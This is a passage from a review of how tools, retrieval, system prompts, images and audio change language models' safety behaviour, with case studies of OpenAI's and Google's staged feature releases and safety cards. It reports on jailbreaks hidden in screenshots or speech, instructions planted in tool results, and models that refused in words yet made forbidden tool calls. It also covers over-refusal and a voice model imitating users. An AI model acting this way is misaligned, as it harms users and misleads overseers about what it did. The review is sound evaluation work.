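A model may also fail to obey its system prompt. Mu and colleagues took the prompt of a real adventure game, added between 1 and 20 simple rules, and ran 100 tests per model. The pass rates of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and two DeepSeek models all approached zero as rules were added, though o3-mini did better than GPT-4o. The real prompts that the researchers collected contained about five rules on average. One of the DeepSeek models, R1, placed the system prompt at the start of the conversation with nothing to distinguish it from the user's text, which a feature list would still count as system prompt support.

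A longer system prompt can help a model refuse off-topic requests. In *OffTopicEval* (2025), Qwen3 30B declined 2.5 percent of disguised off-topic requests with a short system prompt and 23.5 percent with a fuller one. Across the models tested, prompt length hardly affected accuracy on permitted topics, but its effect on refusals varied a lot.

### Tools

Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported in *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?* that web-browsing agents are more vulnerable than chat models built on the same safety-trained weights. They argued for examining an agent's components separately because agents differ from chatbots in many ways at once.

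Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) came close to such an experiment in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*. They sent eight open-weight models the same harmful requests, first in plain chat and then with an agent-style system prompt but no tools. Next they made the relevant tools visible but told the model to reply in words, and finally they told it to use the tools. The table shows the share of requests each model refused.

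| Model | Plain chat | Agent-style prompt, no tools | Tools visible, reply in words | Told to use the tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
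| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

The agent-style prompt made little consistent difference, but all eight models refused less once they could see the tools. Refusal rates in chat predicted the size of the drop poorly. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 12B both refused about 94 percent of requests in chat, but with tools one refused 10 percent and the other 78 percent. Some of the drop may come from differences in measurement, because a language model graded the chat answers while a program checked the responses with tools for particular tool calls.

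*Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) found an even lower refusal rate after changing the whole format at once. The same model refused 58 percent of harmful requests as a chatbot and 3 percent as an agent with a role description, instructions and tools.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested five open-weight models on 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, both in chat and with tools for tasks such as transferring money or changing a student's grade. They counted tool calls defined in advance as unsafe, such as one that skipped a required approval. Of the requests a model refused in chat, between 10 percent (Command R 7B) and 52 percent (Qwen3 14B) led to an unsafe call when it had tools. The tool versions of the requests also asked the model to use particular tools, so the wording changed along with the feature.

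This measure can only find cases that got worse, because it starts from requests the model refused in chat. The results across all harmful requests were more mixed. Qwen3 14B failed to refuse 25 percent of them in chat and made unsafe calls on 54 percent with tools, while the figures for Command R were 33 and 11 percent. For three of the five models, the rate with tools was lower than the rate in chat. The two rates measure different things, since a model can give a harmful answer in words without calling a tool. Command R looked fairly safe mainly because it seldom used tools. It called them on only 11 percent of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

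A smaller comparison, *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), has a stronger version of this problem. It counts a rule as broken in action only if the model uses a tool to break it, so it could not record any such violations in the text-only condition.

The system prompt also affects how safely a model uses tools. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave tools to six models from late 2025 and early 2026 and tried to talk them into forbidden actions, about 756 times per model under each of three system prompts. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden tool calls in 31 percent of runs with a neutral prompt, 73 percent when the prompt added a safety reminder and 16 percent when it encouraged tool use. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 80, 95 and 74 percent. Even with the reminder, the six models refused in words but made the forbidden call anyway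 in a total of 219 runs.

Claude's lead came mostly from runs in which it used no tools. Under the neutral prompt, all six models avoided forbidden calls in only 11 to 24 percent of the runs where they made at least one tool call. These rates are low partly because the test treats almost any use of a data tool as forbidden. The experiment also had no condition without tools, so it is better evidence about the effect of prompts than about the effect of adding tools.

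The largest recent study, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), found much smaller effects. It scored 60,112 answers from six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on tests of bias, truthfulness, refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The models averaged 75.9 percent when they answered directly, 75.1 percent with a scaffold that let them reason in steps and use simple tools, and 75.0 percent with one that added a critic. A third scaffold, which split each question among several calls and combined the results, lowered the average to 68.6 percent.

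That last drop was due more to the test than to the models, because many of the questions were multiple-choice and the scaffold often left out the answer options when it split a question up. The scaffold's effect also depended on the model. On the sycophancy test, Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse with the scaffold, while Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better. On the test of refusals, models improved with the scaffold.

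These results are compatible with the large drops that Rodríguez and colleagues found. Only 125 of the 2,617 questions in Gringras's main study were requests that a model should refuse, and the only tools were a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad. The study shows that scaffolding alone does not necessarily make a model less safe, but it hardly tests what happens when the model can do something harmful.

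Tools can also make models less likely to follow ordinary instructions. In 120 sessions reported in *The Compliance Gap* (2026), models that had tools for delegating the work never followed the instructions about how to carry out a task. Without those tools, they followed the instructions 74.7 percent of the time.

### Web pages and documents

Retrieval is a form of tool use in which the model fetches documents before it answers. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, gave GPT-4o-mini and four small open-weight models access to Wikipedia or the web. On one set of harmful prompts, GPT-4o-mini refused 96 percent of requests without retrieval and 85 to 89 percent with it. On another set, its refusal rate fell from 75 percent to between 57 and 68 percent. Retrieval did not significantly change the safety score of the one model tested on 250 harmless prompts.

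Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, took this effect apart. They used 320 harmful requests and chose the web pages in advance, so that differences in what the models searched for could not affect the result. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1, a safe refusal, to 5, full compliance. The averages for eight open-weight models were:

| Setting | Average harmfulness |
| --- | --- |
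| No web page | 1.80 |
| Relevant page pasted into the prompt | 2.47 |
| Model fetches a relevant page after the harmful request | 2.66 |
| Model fetches the page first, harmful request comes next turn | 2.44 |
| Model fetches an unrelated page | 1.72 |

The share of answers rated 3 or higher rose from 28.7 percent without a page to 47.1 percent when the model fetched a relevant one. Pages could raise ratings without containing harmful instructions. Even pages that argued against the requested act or warned about it raised the average rating to 2.25. In one example, a page about emergency evacuation led a model to write a bomb threat it had refused to write without the page.

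### Images and sound

Unlike OpenAI's tests of o1, *MMAligner* (2026) compares the same unsafe requests as text alone and in a version with an image. When the image was included, refusal rates fell by 26 percent for GPT-5.4-mini, 22 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and an average of 32 percent for four open-weight models. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash also judged pairs of prompts and found the same intent in at least 97 percent of them, which suggests that the drop did not happen just because the image versions were less clear.

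*Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) tested three open-weight reasoning models on 100 harmful instructions, with safety guidance in the prompt. LLaVA-CoT gave no harmful answers when the instruction was text, but gave them 51.5 percent of the time when it was in an image. The rate rose from 25.3 to 39.2 percent for R1-OneVision and from 2 to 21 percent for MiMo-VL-7B. LLaVA-CoT had the lowest rate with text and the largest increase with images, so its text result would have been a particularly bad basis for deciding to add image input.

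The results for audio are more mixed. *AHELM* (2025) tested models with spoken attempts to get around refusals. A GPT-4o model that received the audio directly refused 99.4 percent of the time, and a separate GPT-4o snapshot given a transcript refused 98.9 percent. The same test also includes a rare comparison between a preview and its successor. Google's experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash refused 31.1 percent of the time and the finished version 30.6 percent, so the preview was a good guide to the finished version on this test, though both did rather poorly.

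*VoxSafeBench* (2026) also found that models kept refusing openly harmful requests when someone said them aloud, and that the Gemini models refused more. However, the models often missed information that was only in the sound. GPT-4o-Audio detected background speech in 57.5 percent of cases but took it into account in only 8.3 percent, while Gemini 3 Pro did so in 94.3 percent.

*RedVox* (2026), which is less reassuring, compared written requests, written requests with a sound attached, and spoken requests in several languages. Spoken requests drew the most unsafe or controversial answers, from 10 to 44 percent depending on the model. For most of the open-weight models, attaching even silence or noise to a written request made harmful answers more common. *RedVox* counts controversial answers as well as unsafe ones and finds more harmful behavior outside English, which may partly explain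 why its results look worse than those of the other two tests.

### Why features change behavior

The most common explanation is that companies do most of their safety training on chat text. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) notes that multimodal models typically inherit their safety from the underlying text model and get little safety training on images. Gupta and colleagues similarly argue that a model's training to refuse requests in text may not control what it does with tools.

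Measurements inside the models support part of this. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) measured attention in the layers most involved in refusing. Harmful words received 16 percent of the model's attention to the text, while harmful parts of an image received 3 percent of its attention to the image. This suggests that harmful content in an image has less influence on whether the model refuses. However, the two percentages aren't directly comparable, because an image usually takes up far more of a model's input than a short sentence.

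Tools seem to affect refusal after the model has recognized the danger. With tools present, Rodríguez and colleagues could still tell from a model's internal activity whether a request was harmful, but that activity had to reach a higher level before the model refused. In signal detection terms, tools seem to change the threshold for refusing (c) more than the ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones (d′). Gupta and colleagues found that a pattern of activity linked to refusal weakened in four of five models when tools were present. Restoring it prevented between 13 and 90 percent of the unsafe tool calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from using any tool. Weaker refusal therefore only partly explains the unsafe calls.

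A second explanation is that models lose track of the request or the rules in long inputs. When Mu and colleagues filled a conversation with examples of unrelated tasks, a version of Llama 3.1 8B lost track of its system prompt more often as the conversation grew. But length does not explain the retrieval results well. Yu and colleagues found that a single retrieved document caused most of the change and adding more made little difference. In the experiment by Nawal and colleagues, adding unrelated pages also made the input longer but did not make the answers more harmful.

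Nawal and colleagues suggest instead that a relevant page brings up harmful knowledge the model already has, and that a model is less likely to refuse a task it has already started. The second idea fits the finding that the score was lower when the model fetched the page before it saw the harmful request. Adding an unrelated harmless turn to the conversation lowered the score only about a third as much.

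Agents also tend to work in steps, which can hide a task's overall purpose, as in Anthropic's red teaming of Fable 5.1. This can also happen by accident, as in Gringras's third scaffold, where each call received only part of the question. But Gringras used multiple-choice tests, so the experiment shows how context gets lost but doesn't measure how often a harmful goal would get through.

Finally, tools expose models to text from strangers, which can contain instructions. Mu and colleagues tested how often Llama 3.1 8B follows such instructions, using the easiest tasks in AgentDojo, a test that plants them in tool results. The model carried out the planted task in 4.2 percent of cases. After further training on realistic system prompts and tool use, it did so in 0.9 percent and completed more of its real tasks. Companies can therefore train models to resist such instructions.

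### How much tools add to ability

Yu and colleagues also measured how retrieval affected answer quality. On questions about Wikipedia articles, a small Llama model scored 2.15 out of 5 without retrieval and 2.95 with it, using the same weights. On questions about web pages, its score rose from 3.30 to as much as 3.68. A test without retrieval would have underestimated both how useful the model was with retrieval and how often it would comply with harmful requests.

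For longer tasks, the gap can be much larger. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a review of how academic papers report what models can do, cites METR's finding that better elicitation changed results on some agent tasks much more than a newer model version did. It also cites Apollo Research's observation that models that fail on the first attempt without tools often succeed with a better setup. These findings suggest that a test score reflects both the model and its setup.

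No standard correction converts a score without tools into a score with them, because the effect of tools depends on the task. A model that cannot run programs cannot complete a task that requires running one, but tools may not help it answer a question of simple recall. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) warns that even its tests with tools may have underestimated what the model could do because the browser and terminal tools were basic, even though the developers had trained the model specifically to be dangerous.

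Bad scaffolding can lower scores too. Gringras found that splitting up questions cut some models' accuracy on a test of truthfulness by as much as 38 points. During development, a bug in the program that read the answers created a false gap of 48 points on another test. Developers should therefore test a preview with the best tools available, including tools they do not yet offer to customers.

### What carries over to the models of late 2026

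Most of the biggest effects come from small open-weight models, some of them from 2024, and stronger models often show smaller effects. In the experiment by Nawal and colleagues, pages that warned against a harmful act raised average harmfulness by 0.45 points on the open-weight models but by less than 0.1 on GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet. Model age can't fully explain this difference, because GPT-4 is older than all of the open-weight models, and harmfulness rose by 0.39 and 0.61 on two newer Gemini models.

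Some recent commercial models still changed a lot. A different system prompt moved GPT-5.2's rate of safe tool use by 57 points, and images made GPT-5.4-mini refuse noticeably less. Adding tools or images probably still tends to weaken refusals in late 2026, at least where companies have not trained specifically against it. The sizes of these effects are much less likely to carry over, so Llama 3.1 8B's drop of 84 points is not a sound estimate for a current frontier model.

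There is little evidence on the newest models. Only Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment includes GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and it varied system prompts, not tools or images. With 30 requests, one answer changes the refusal rate by more than 3 percentage points. A firm would need about 430 separate requests in each setting to have an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result if refusals fell from 95 to 90 percent.

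## GPT-4's image input and GPT-4o's voice, held back at launch

OpenAI has twice launched a model while holding back something the model could already do. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, the public could send text but not images. When it released GPT-4o in May 2024, people could send images but could not use the new voice or have the model generate pictures. OpenAI spent part of each delay testing the withheld feature and later published the results in a system card. Both models are now obsolete, but the cards record what testers could learn only once they had the feature.

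| Feature | Announced | Reached users | Published tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4's image input | March 14, 2023 | ChatGPT rollout announced September 25, API access November 6, 2023 | System card, September 25, 2023 |
| GPT-4o's voice | May 13, 2024 | Limited trial first | System card, August 8, 2024 |
| GPT-4o's image output | May 13, 2024 | March 25, 2025 | Addendum, same day |

### A trial with blind users

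At GPT-4's launch, OpenAI called image input a "research preview" and gave it to a single partner. The feature already worked. *OpenAI's GPT-4 is a safer and more useful ChatGPT that understands images* (The Decoder, 2023) describes a livestream in which OpenAI's Greg Brockman had the model write a working website from a handwritten note. Brockman also said the company was still trying to make the feature faster, so safety was not the only reason for the delay.

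The partner was Be My Eyes, a Danish startup that connects blind people with sighted volunteers. Its employees began testing in early February, a month before the public had GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *Be My Eyes*. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) reports that nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tried the feature from March to early August, and that by September 16,000 testers were requesting 25,000 image descriptions a day.

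Testers reported that the model made basic mistakes with great confidence, such as listing a menu item that did not exist. Be My Eyes told users not to rely on it to read prescriptions, check for allergens or cross the street. OpenAI reported that errors became rarer and less severe during the trial, but gave no figures.

Faces were the hardest problem. Biometric Update reported that Sandhini Agarwal, an OpenAI policy researcher, said the model could identify public figures, such as people with a Wikipedia page. It also reported that OpenAI was unsure what the model might say about a stranger's gender or emotions. By July 2023, according to Deccan Herald, the Be My Eyes app had stopped describing faces to one tester in New Zealand. But many blind testers badly wanted those descriptions, including of their own relatives. OpenAI said it was designing a way for the app to describe faces without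 naming anyone. A refusal test would have counted each withheld description as a success, so it's hard to see how a test set would have shown OpenAI that blind users wanted them.

More than a thousand other people used image input in a three-month developer trial. OpenAI sampled their traffic from July and August and found that 20 percent of prompts asked for a general explanation or description, with questions such as "who is this?"

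### What the vision card tested

Outsiders could not learn from the March release whether GPT-4 would identify people from photographs. For the September card, OpenAI tested this with pictures of celebrities, members of Congress and its own employees. After mitigation, the model refused more than 98 percent of the requests, and OpenAI reported that it could reduce the model's accuracy at naming people to zero.

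OpenAI also turned a large set of known text jailbreaks into screenshots. A filter that checks only the typed message misses a harmful question inside a picture, so OpenAI added a tool that extracts text from images and passes it to the existing moderation system. With this tool and further training, the model reached OpenAI's target of refusing 100 percent of a set of screenshotted requests.

Another test replaced up to two words of a harmful request with pictures, such as a knife for "kill". OpenAI trained the model on such examples and then found that it refused 97.2 percent of requests for illegal advice and 100 percent of requests for "ungrounded inferences", such as judging someone's personality from a photo. The only before-and-after figures OpenAI gave for this training measure the style of refusals, which affects how tiresome the model is but not how safe it is. The share of refusals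 that were suitably short rose from 44.4 to 72.2 percent for illegal advice and from 7.5 to 50 percent for ungrounded inferences.

Red teamers found weaknesses that a text-only test would have missed. The model usually refused to praise a well-known hate group named by the user, but sometimes wrote songs or poems praising a hate figure when given only a picture. It also read medical scans inconsistently and could confuse the patient's left and right. OpenAI concluded that the model was unfit for any medical function.

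For text alone, the new version refused as well as the original GPT-4, so a firm that had relied on the March results for a text product had no reason to regret it. OpenAI also carried over GPT-4's ratings for areas such as weapons development because it judged that images did not meaningfully change what the model could do. The card includes no separate test to support that judgment.

### Four rounds of red teaming

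Before GPT-4o, ChatGPT's voice mode chained three models. One transcribed the user's speech, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 answered in text, and a third read the answer aloud. GPT-4o takes in and produces sound directly, so it can pick up a speaker's tone and imitate a voice.

OpenAI said in *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) that it needed time to work on infrastructure, usability and safety before releasing the other features. It published a short risk scorecard at launch and promised a full system card later. The *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) appeared 87 days after developers gained access to the text and image version.

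More than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, tested GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024. The public launch came in the middle of this testing.

| Phase | Red teamers | Version | What it took in | What it produced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | Early checkpoints | Audio, text | Audio, text |
| 2 | 30 | Checkpoints with early safeguards | Audio, images, text | Audio, text |
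| 3 | 65 | Later checkpoints and release candidates | Audio, images, text | Audio, images, text |
| 4 | 65 | Final candidates | Audio, video | Audio |

Red teamers tested single exchanges in the first phase, added longer conversations in the second, and tested only longer conversations in the last two. They used an internal tool until phase 4, when they spoke to the model in real time through the iPhone app.

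None of the four phases covered the GPT-4o API, which developers would build on. OpenAI stated in the card that red teaming of the API was still under way and that its account of the risks focused on ChatGPT. The text version was already public when METR tested the model's ability to act on its own and Apollo Research tested its ability to scheme.

### Voices, speakers and accents

During testing, GPT-4o occasionally began speaking in the user's own voice. In one recording OpenAI published, the model shouts "No!" and then continues in a voice much like the red teamer's. OpenAI trained the model to use a few preset voices and added a classifier that stops the output if its voice differs from the chosen one. The model still had this tendency, so safety depended on the classifier.

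In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation. Its precision in English was 0.96, so 4 percent of its alarms were false. That share depends on how many real deviations the test contained. If they made up half of the samples, the classifier also flagged about 4 percent of the normal ones (0.5 ÷ 0.96 − 0.5 ≈ 0.02, out of 0.5). At that rate, nearly all alarms would be false in everyday use, where deviations are rare. OpenAI acknowledged that its system might end more conversations than necessary, particularly outside English.

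For questions about who was speaking, OpenAI compared an early version of GPT-4o with the deployed one:

| Correct behavior | Early version | Deployed version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuses to identify someone by voice | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Names the person associated with a famous quotation | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Handles questions about a speaker's traits properly | 0.60 | 0.84 |

OpenAI puts the first two gains at 14 and 12 points, presumably from unrounded scores. The last row covers questions the model should decline, such as how intelligent a speaker is, and questions it may answer, such as whether an accent sounds British. Unlike many safety measures, the training improved both refusals and legitimate answers, although the deployed model still got 17 percent of the famous quotations wrong.

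Ordinary harmful requests were less of a problem. OpenAI converted its text tests to speech and ran them on the voice model, and also reported text scores for the version of GPT-4o then in production:

| Score | Production version, text | Voice version, text | Voice version, audio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests, not_unsafe | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| Harmless requests, not_overrefuse | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
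| Non-violent crime, not_unsafe | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.0 |

The card lists the voice model as a "new" GPT-4o, so people who switched to voice probably also switched snapshots. The change of snapshot made little difference here. Text refusals transferred well to audio, as they did in some later audio experiments.

However, those near-perfect scores come from clean, synthetic speech and may not hold in noisy conditions. OpenAI reported anecdotal evidence that background noise, echoes, poor recordings and interruptions made the model less safe, and it did not have a complete fix.

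GPT-4o's voice was rated less risky than its text in one area, persuasion. Its written arguments were just persuasive enough for a medium risk rating, while its spoken ones were rated low. In a study of more than 3,800 people, AI audio clips had 78 percent of the effect of human recordings on political opinions, and AI conversations had 65 percent of the effect of human conversations.

### Image output, ten months later

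GPT-4o's image output took much longer. It arrived more than ten months after OpenAI announced it, according to the programmer and blogger Willison. Red teamers had tried a checkpoint with image output in phase 3, but OpenAI ran new tests before the release.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) shows how much one layer of protection added. Below, "filters" are classifiers that block prompts or finished images, and "refusals" means the chat model can also decline to start the image generator.

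| Source of prompts | not_unsafe, filters only | not_unsafe, filters and refusals | not_overrefuse, filters only | not_overrefuse, filters and refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human red teamers | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.941 | 0.856 |
| Automated red teaming | 0.969 | 0.975 | 0.899 | 0.830 |
| Real-world scenarios | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.996 | 0.993 |

On the red teamers' prompts, refusals stopped another 16 violations per 1,000 harmful requests but also blocked another 85 per 1,000 harmless ones. They made little difference on the real-world prompts. The system did worst at preventing violations on those prompts, even though they were not written as attacks. OpenAI gave no explanation, but the sets contain different requests. The addendum includes no results with all safeguards switched off.

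OpenAI had deliberately loosened its rules. Its earlier image generators tried to block all pictures of public figures, whereas GPT-4o could depict adult public figures unless they opted out. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, by OpenAI's head of model behavior (writing as reservoirsamples), described a move from blanket refusals to a narrower focus on real-world harm. OpenAI still did not let users edit uploaded photorealistic images of children, and said it would consider later whether it could safely allow this.

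OpenAI stated in a footnote that the launch did not trigger tests for catastrophic risks beyond those it had run for GPT-4o. Most of those tests had covered text and image input. OpenAI also warned in the addendum that, without safeguards, the new feature could generate images with instructions for making weapons.

### The case for staged release

OpenAI had earlier staged the release of its text generator GPT-2, in 2019. It feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it published only the smallest version in February. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, after reporting no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI could not take back GPT-2's weights once people had downloaded them. Staging was more useful for GPT-4 because the model ran on servers OpenAI controlled, so the company could change or withdraw a feature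 if a trial went badly.

OpenAI later called its approach "iterative deployment". Releasing a model with fewer features, or to fewer people, limits the harm that an unexpected failure can do, and the developer learns things from real use that it would not have thought to test. The Be My Eyes trial supports this fairly well, since it revealed the model's confident errors and the demand for face descriptions.

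A company learns little about attackers from cooperative testers, because someone who photographs a menu has no reason to hide a forbidden question in a screenshot. The evidence on attacks came mostly from red teamers and purpose-built tests. OpenAI could have done that work without releasing the text version first; the staged release only gave it more time.

A more basic objection is that lessons from text do not transfer to images or voice. The two system cards partly support this. GPT-4o's refusals of familiar harmful requests did transfer to clear speech. But attackers could get past text filters by putting a jailbreak in a screenshot, and text use could not have taught OpenAI how to stop a model from copying its user's voice.

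Giving each feature its own card answers this objection if the card covers the product people will use and appears before they depend on it. The GPT-4V card came out six weeks before developers got image input through the API, according to the dates in Roboflow's *GPT-4 with Vision*. The GPT-4o card was weaker on this point because its API testing was unfinished, and the image addendum relied on old tests for the most serious risks. Separate cards answer the objection only to the extent that OpenAI repeats the tests whose results the new feature could change.

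### Image and voice testing in 2026

Image input is now a standard part of a release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) lists vision tests alongside text tests in its contents. OpenAI and Google still publish separate cards for image generation, such as Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026).

OpenAI has also filled the gap left by the 2025 footnote. For the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, it adapted its biology and hacking tests by having the model draw its reasoning and answer inside an image. Neither version of the model reached the "High" threshold. In a separate test with prompts designed to produce forbidden images, the main version let 1.09 percent through and its predecessor 1.64 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

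Voice tests now use real recordings from people who agreed to share them. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) compares a new voice model, GPT-Live-1, with the one behind ChatGPT's previous voice mode. On real prompts about illegal behavior, the safety score rose from 0.74 to 0.97. OpenAI had picked cases that the older model handled badly, which exaggerates the improvement and makes these scores hard to compare with those from 2024.

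On synthetic prompts, the score for handling emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to the model, rose from 0.72 to 0.91, but on real ones it fell from 0.88 to 0.82. The fall was not statistically significant, but synthetic tests alone would have suggested a clear success. This is some of the better evidence for learning from real use. OpenAI first noticed the risk in GPT-4o's testers, one of whom told the model, "This is our last day together."

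GPT-Live also launched in stages. When it came out in July 2026, it had no video or screen sharing in ChatGPT (MacRumors, 2026). It reached developers on September 10 with OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). It could pass work to other models but could not run code itself, and OpenAI said it would reassess cybersecurity safeguards before giving the model more tools.

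## Google's Gemini models released as "experimental" or "preview"

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro under "experimental" or "preview" labels, but they lacked far fewer features than o1-preview did. All three could accept text, images, audio and video. Developers had less reason to worry about missing features than about how soon Google would replace the version they had tested and how much it had published about that version's safety.

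| Version | Released | Label | Published safety results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 Pro (03-25) | March 25, 2025 | Experimental | Card on April 16; dangerous-capability results by May 9 |
| 2.5 Pro (05-06) | May 6, 2025 | Preview | Card on May 9, with some tests repeated |
| 2.5 Pro, final | June 2025 | Generally available | Technical report in June; revised card on June 27 |
| 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | Preview | Card the same day; risk report that month |
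| 3.1 Pro | February 19, 2026 | Preview | Card the same day |

Most of the card dates come from Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the index kept by Google's AI lab.

### Three weeks without a card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing a safety report. *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, Fortune, 2025) reported that critics considered this a breach of public commitments. At the White House in July 2023, Google had pledged to publish a report on every major public release more powerful than existing models, covering dangerous capabilities, limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial tests. Google had also accepted a G7 code of conduct in October 2023 and further commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Both called for public information about what a model can do and where people should not use it.

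Under the Seoul commitments, companies also promised to explain what part outsiders such as governments play in assessing their models. Google did not answer when Fortune asked whether the US or UK safety institute had tested 2.5 Pro. Google said on April 2 that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) followed on April 16 and was six pages long. In it, Google promised a report on dangerous capabilities soon and a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available. Kahn and Nolan (2025) report in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that a spokesperson called any suggestion that Google had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate".

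In the replies that Fortune published, Google did not explain why it thought so. Google could argue that the pledges, as Fortune describes them, set no deadline. The "experimental" label is a weaker defense, because Google was already offering the model widely, including to American college students. Google may have treated the label as an exemption before. Its index of model cards has none for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which, according to a footnote there, Google released only as an experimental model.

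Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the April card "meager". He suspected that Google had not finished its safety tests, or that it now withheld results until a model reached all users. Public evidence doesn't show which is true. Google had said that it ran "development" and "assurance" evaluations before the release, but its cards list dangerous-capability tests separately. It later wrote that tests of the older Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that 2.5 was unlikely to reach dangerous levels. Google may therefore have been willing to release 2.5 Pro before testing it fully, though it has not said when it ran the dangerous-capability tests.

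### One name, two snapshots

On May 9, Google replaced the card with a 17-page version covering two snapshots. In the April card, Google had called the March model "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview". In the new one, it renamed that model "Experimental (03-25)" and used "Preview" for the snapshot released on May 6. Google explained the change only in a footnote, so readers who missed it could attribute the April results to the wrong model.

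The May card includes the dangerous-capability results and corrections to some earlier figures, so Google must have first published the results between April 16 and May 9, roughly three to six weeks after the release. The results come from tests under the Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind's policy on severe risks. The policy defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. Lower "alert thresholds" give early warning.

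The March model did not reach any critical level, but it passed the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks. In response, Google planned more frequent testing and faster work on safeguards. Firms had been building on the model for weeks before this information became public.

Google repeated only part of the cyber tests on the May snapshot, along with a child-safety assessment. The results were similar, with the May snapshot solving 22 of 48 hacking challenges and the March one 21. For weapons, AI research and deceptive behavior, Google relied on the March results. Google reasoned that the March model had stayed below the alert thresholds in those areas, which leave enough room for a model to improve before the next regular round of tests. This is a sensible way to avoid repeating every test after six weeks, but the weapons results in the "Preview" card describe the Experimental model.

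Google did report its automated safety scores for both snapshots. They are changes in percentage points relative to an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Measure | Experimental (03-25) | Preview (05-06) | Better if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule violations, text | −7.0 | −8.6 | Lower |
| Rule violations, several languages | −2.14 | −1.87 | Lower |
| Rule violations, image input | −0.8 | −2.8 | Lower |
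| Tone of refusals | +5.7 | +7.9 | Higher |
| Following instructions while staying safe | +4.3 | +10.9 | Higher |

The May snapshot was better on everything except the multilingual test, where the difference was small. A firm that had relied on the March results would mostly have got a better model than it expected. But Google gave no absolute rates, so we can't tell whether the 1.6-point drop in text violations (8.6 − 7.0) is a large share of what remained. Google also named over-refusal as one of the model's main safety limitations but gave no figure for it. Some of the drop in violations could therefore come from the model refusing more, although its better score for following instructions makes it unlikely that this explains all of it.

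The update also made the model slightly worse at some tasks. Of the eleven ability benchmarks with scores for both snapshots, scores rose on two coding tests and fell on the other nine. The largest drop, from 69.4 to 65.6 percent, was on Vibe-Eval, a test of image understanding. Some of these differences may be noise, but a shop that had chosen the March model to examine photographs of damaged shoes would have had reason to test whether the updated model did this as well.

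Google changed some scores without changing the model's weights. It recalculated the March model's result on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, using the method of METR, the nonprofit that tested o1. The summary table in the May card gives the new score as 0.73, where 1 matches a good human-written solution, but the card's text still puts the average at roughly 10 to 30 percent of expert performance. Someone comparing successive cards could easily mistake a change in scoring for a change in the model.

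In June, Google released another preview, made 2.5 Pro generally available and published the promised technical report. Google found that the model had reached no critical capability level and described the 2.5 models as much better at giving safe answers without lecturing users. The revised card appeared on June 27, 94 days after the first public release. People had therefore spent about three months using and building on versions of 2.5 Pro without the fullest report. Waiting until general availability to publish that report makes sense if few people use the earlier versions.

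### Gemini 3 Pro never left preview

Google did much better at publishing safety documentation for Gemini 3 Pro. It published the model card on November 18, 2025, the day it released the preview, and a separate report on severe risks that month. The preview supported function calling, search and code execution, but not computer use, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Preview* documentation.

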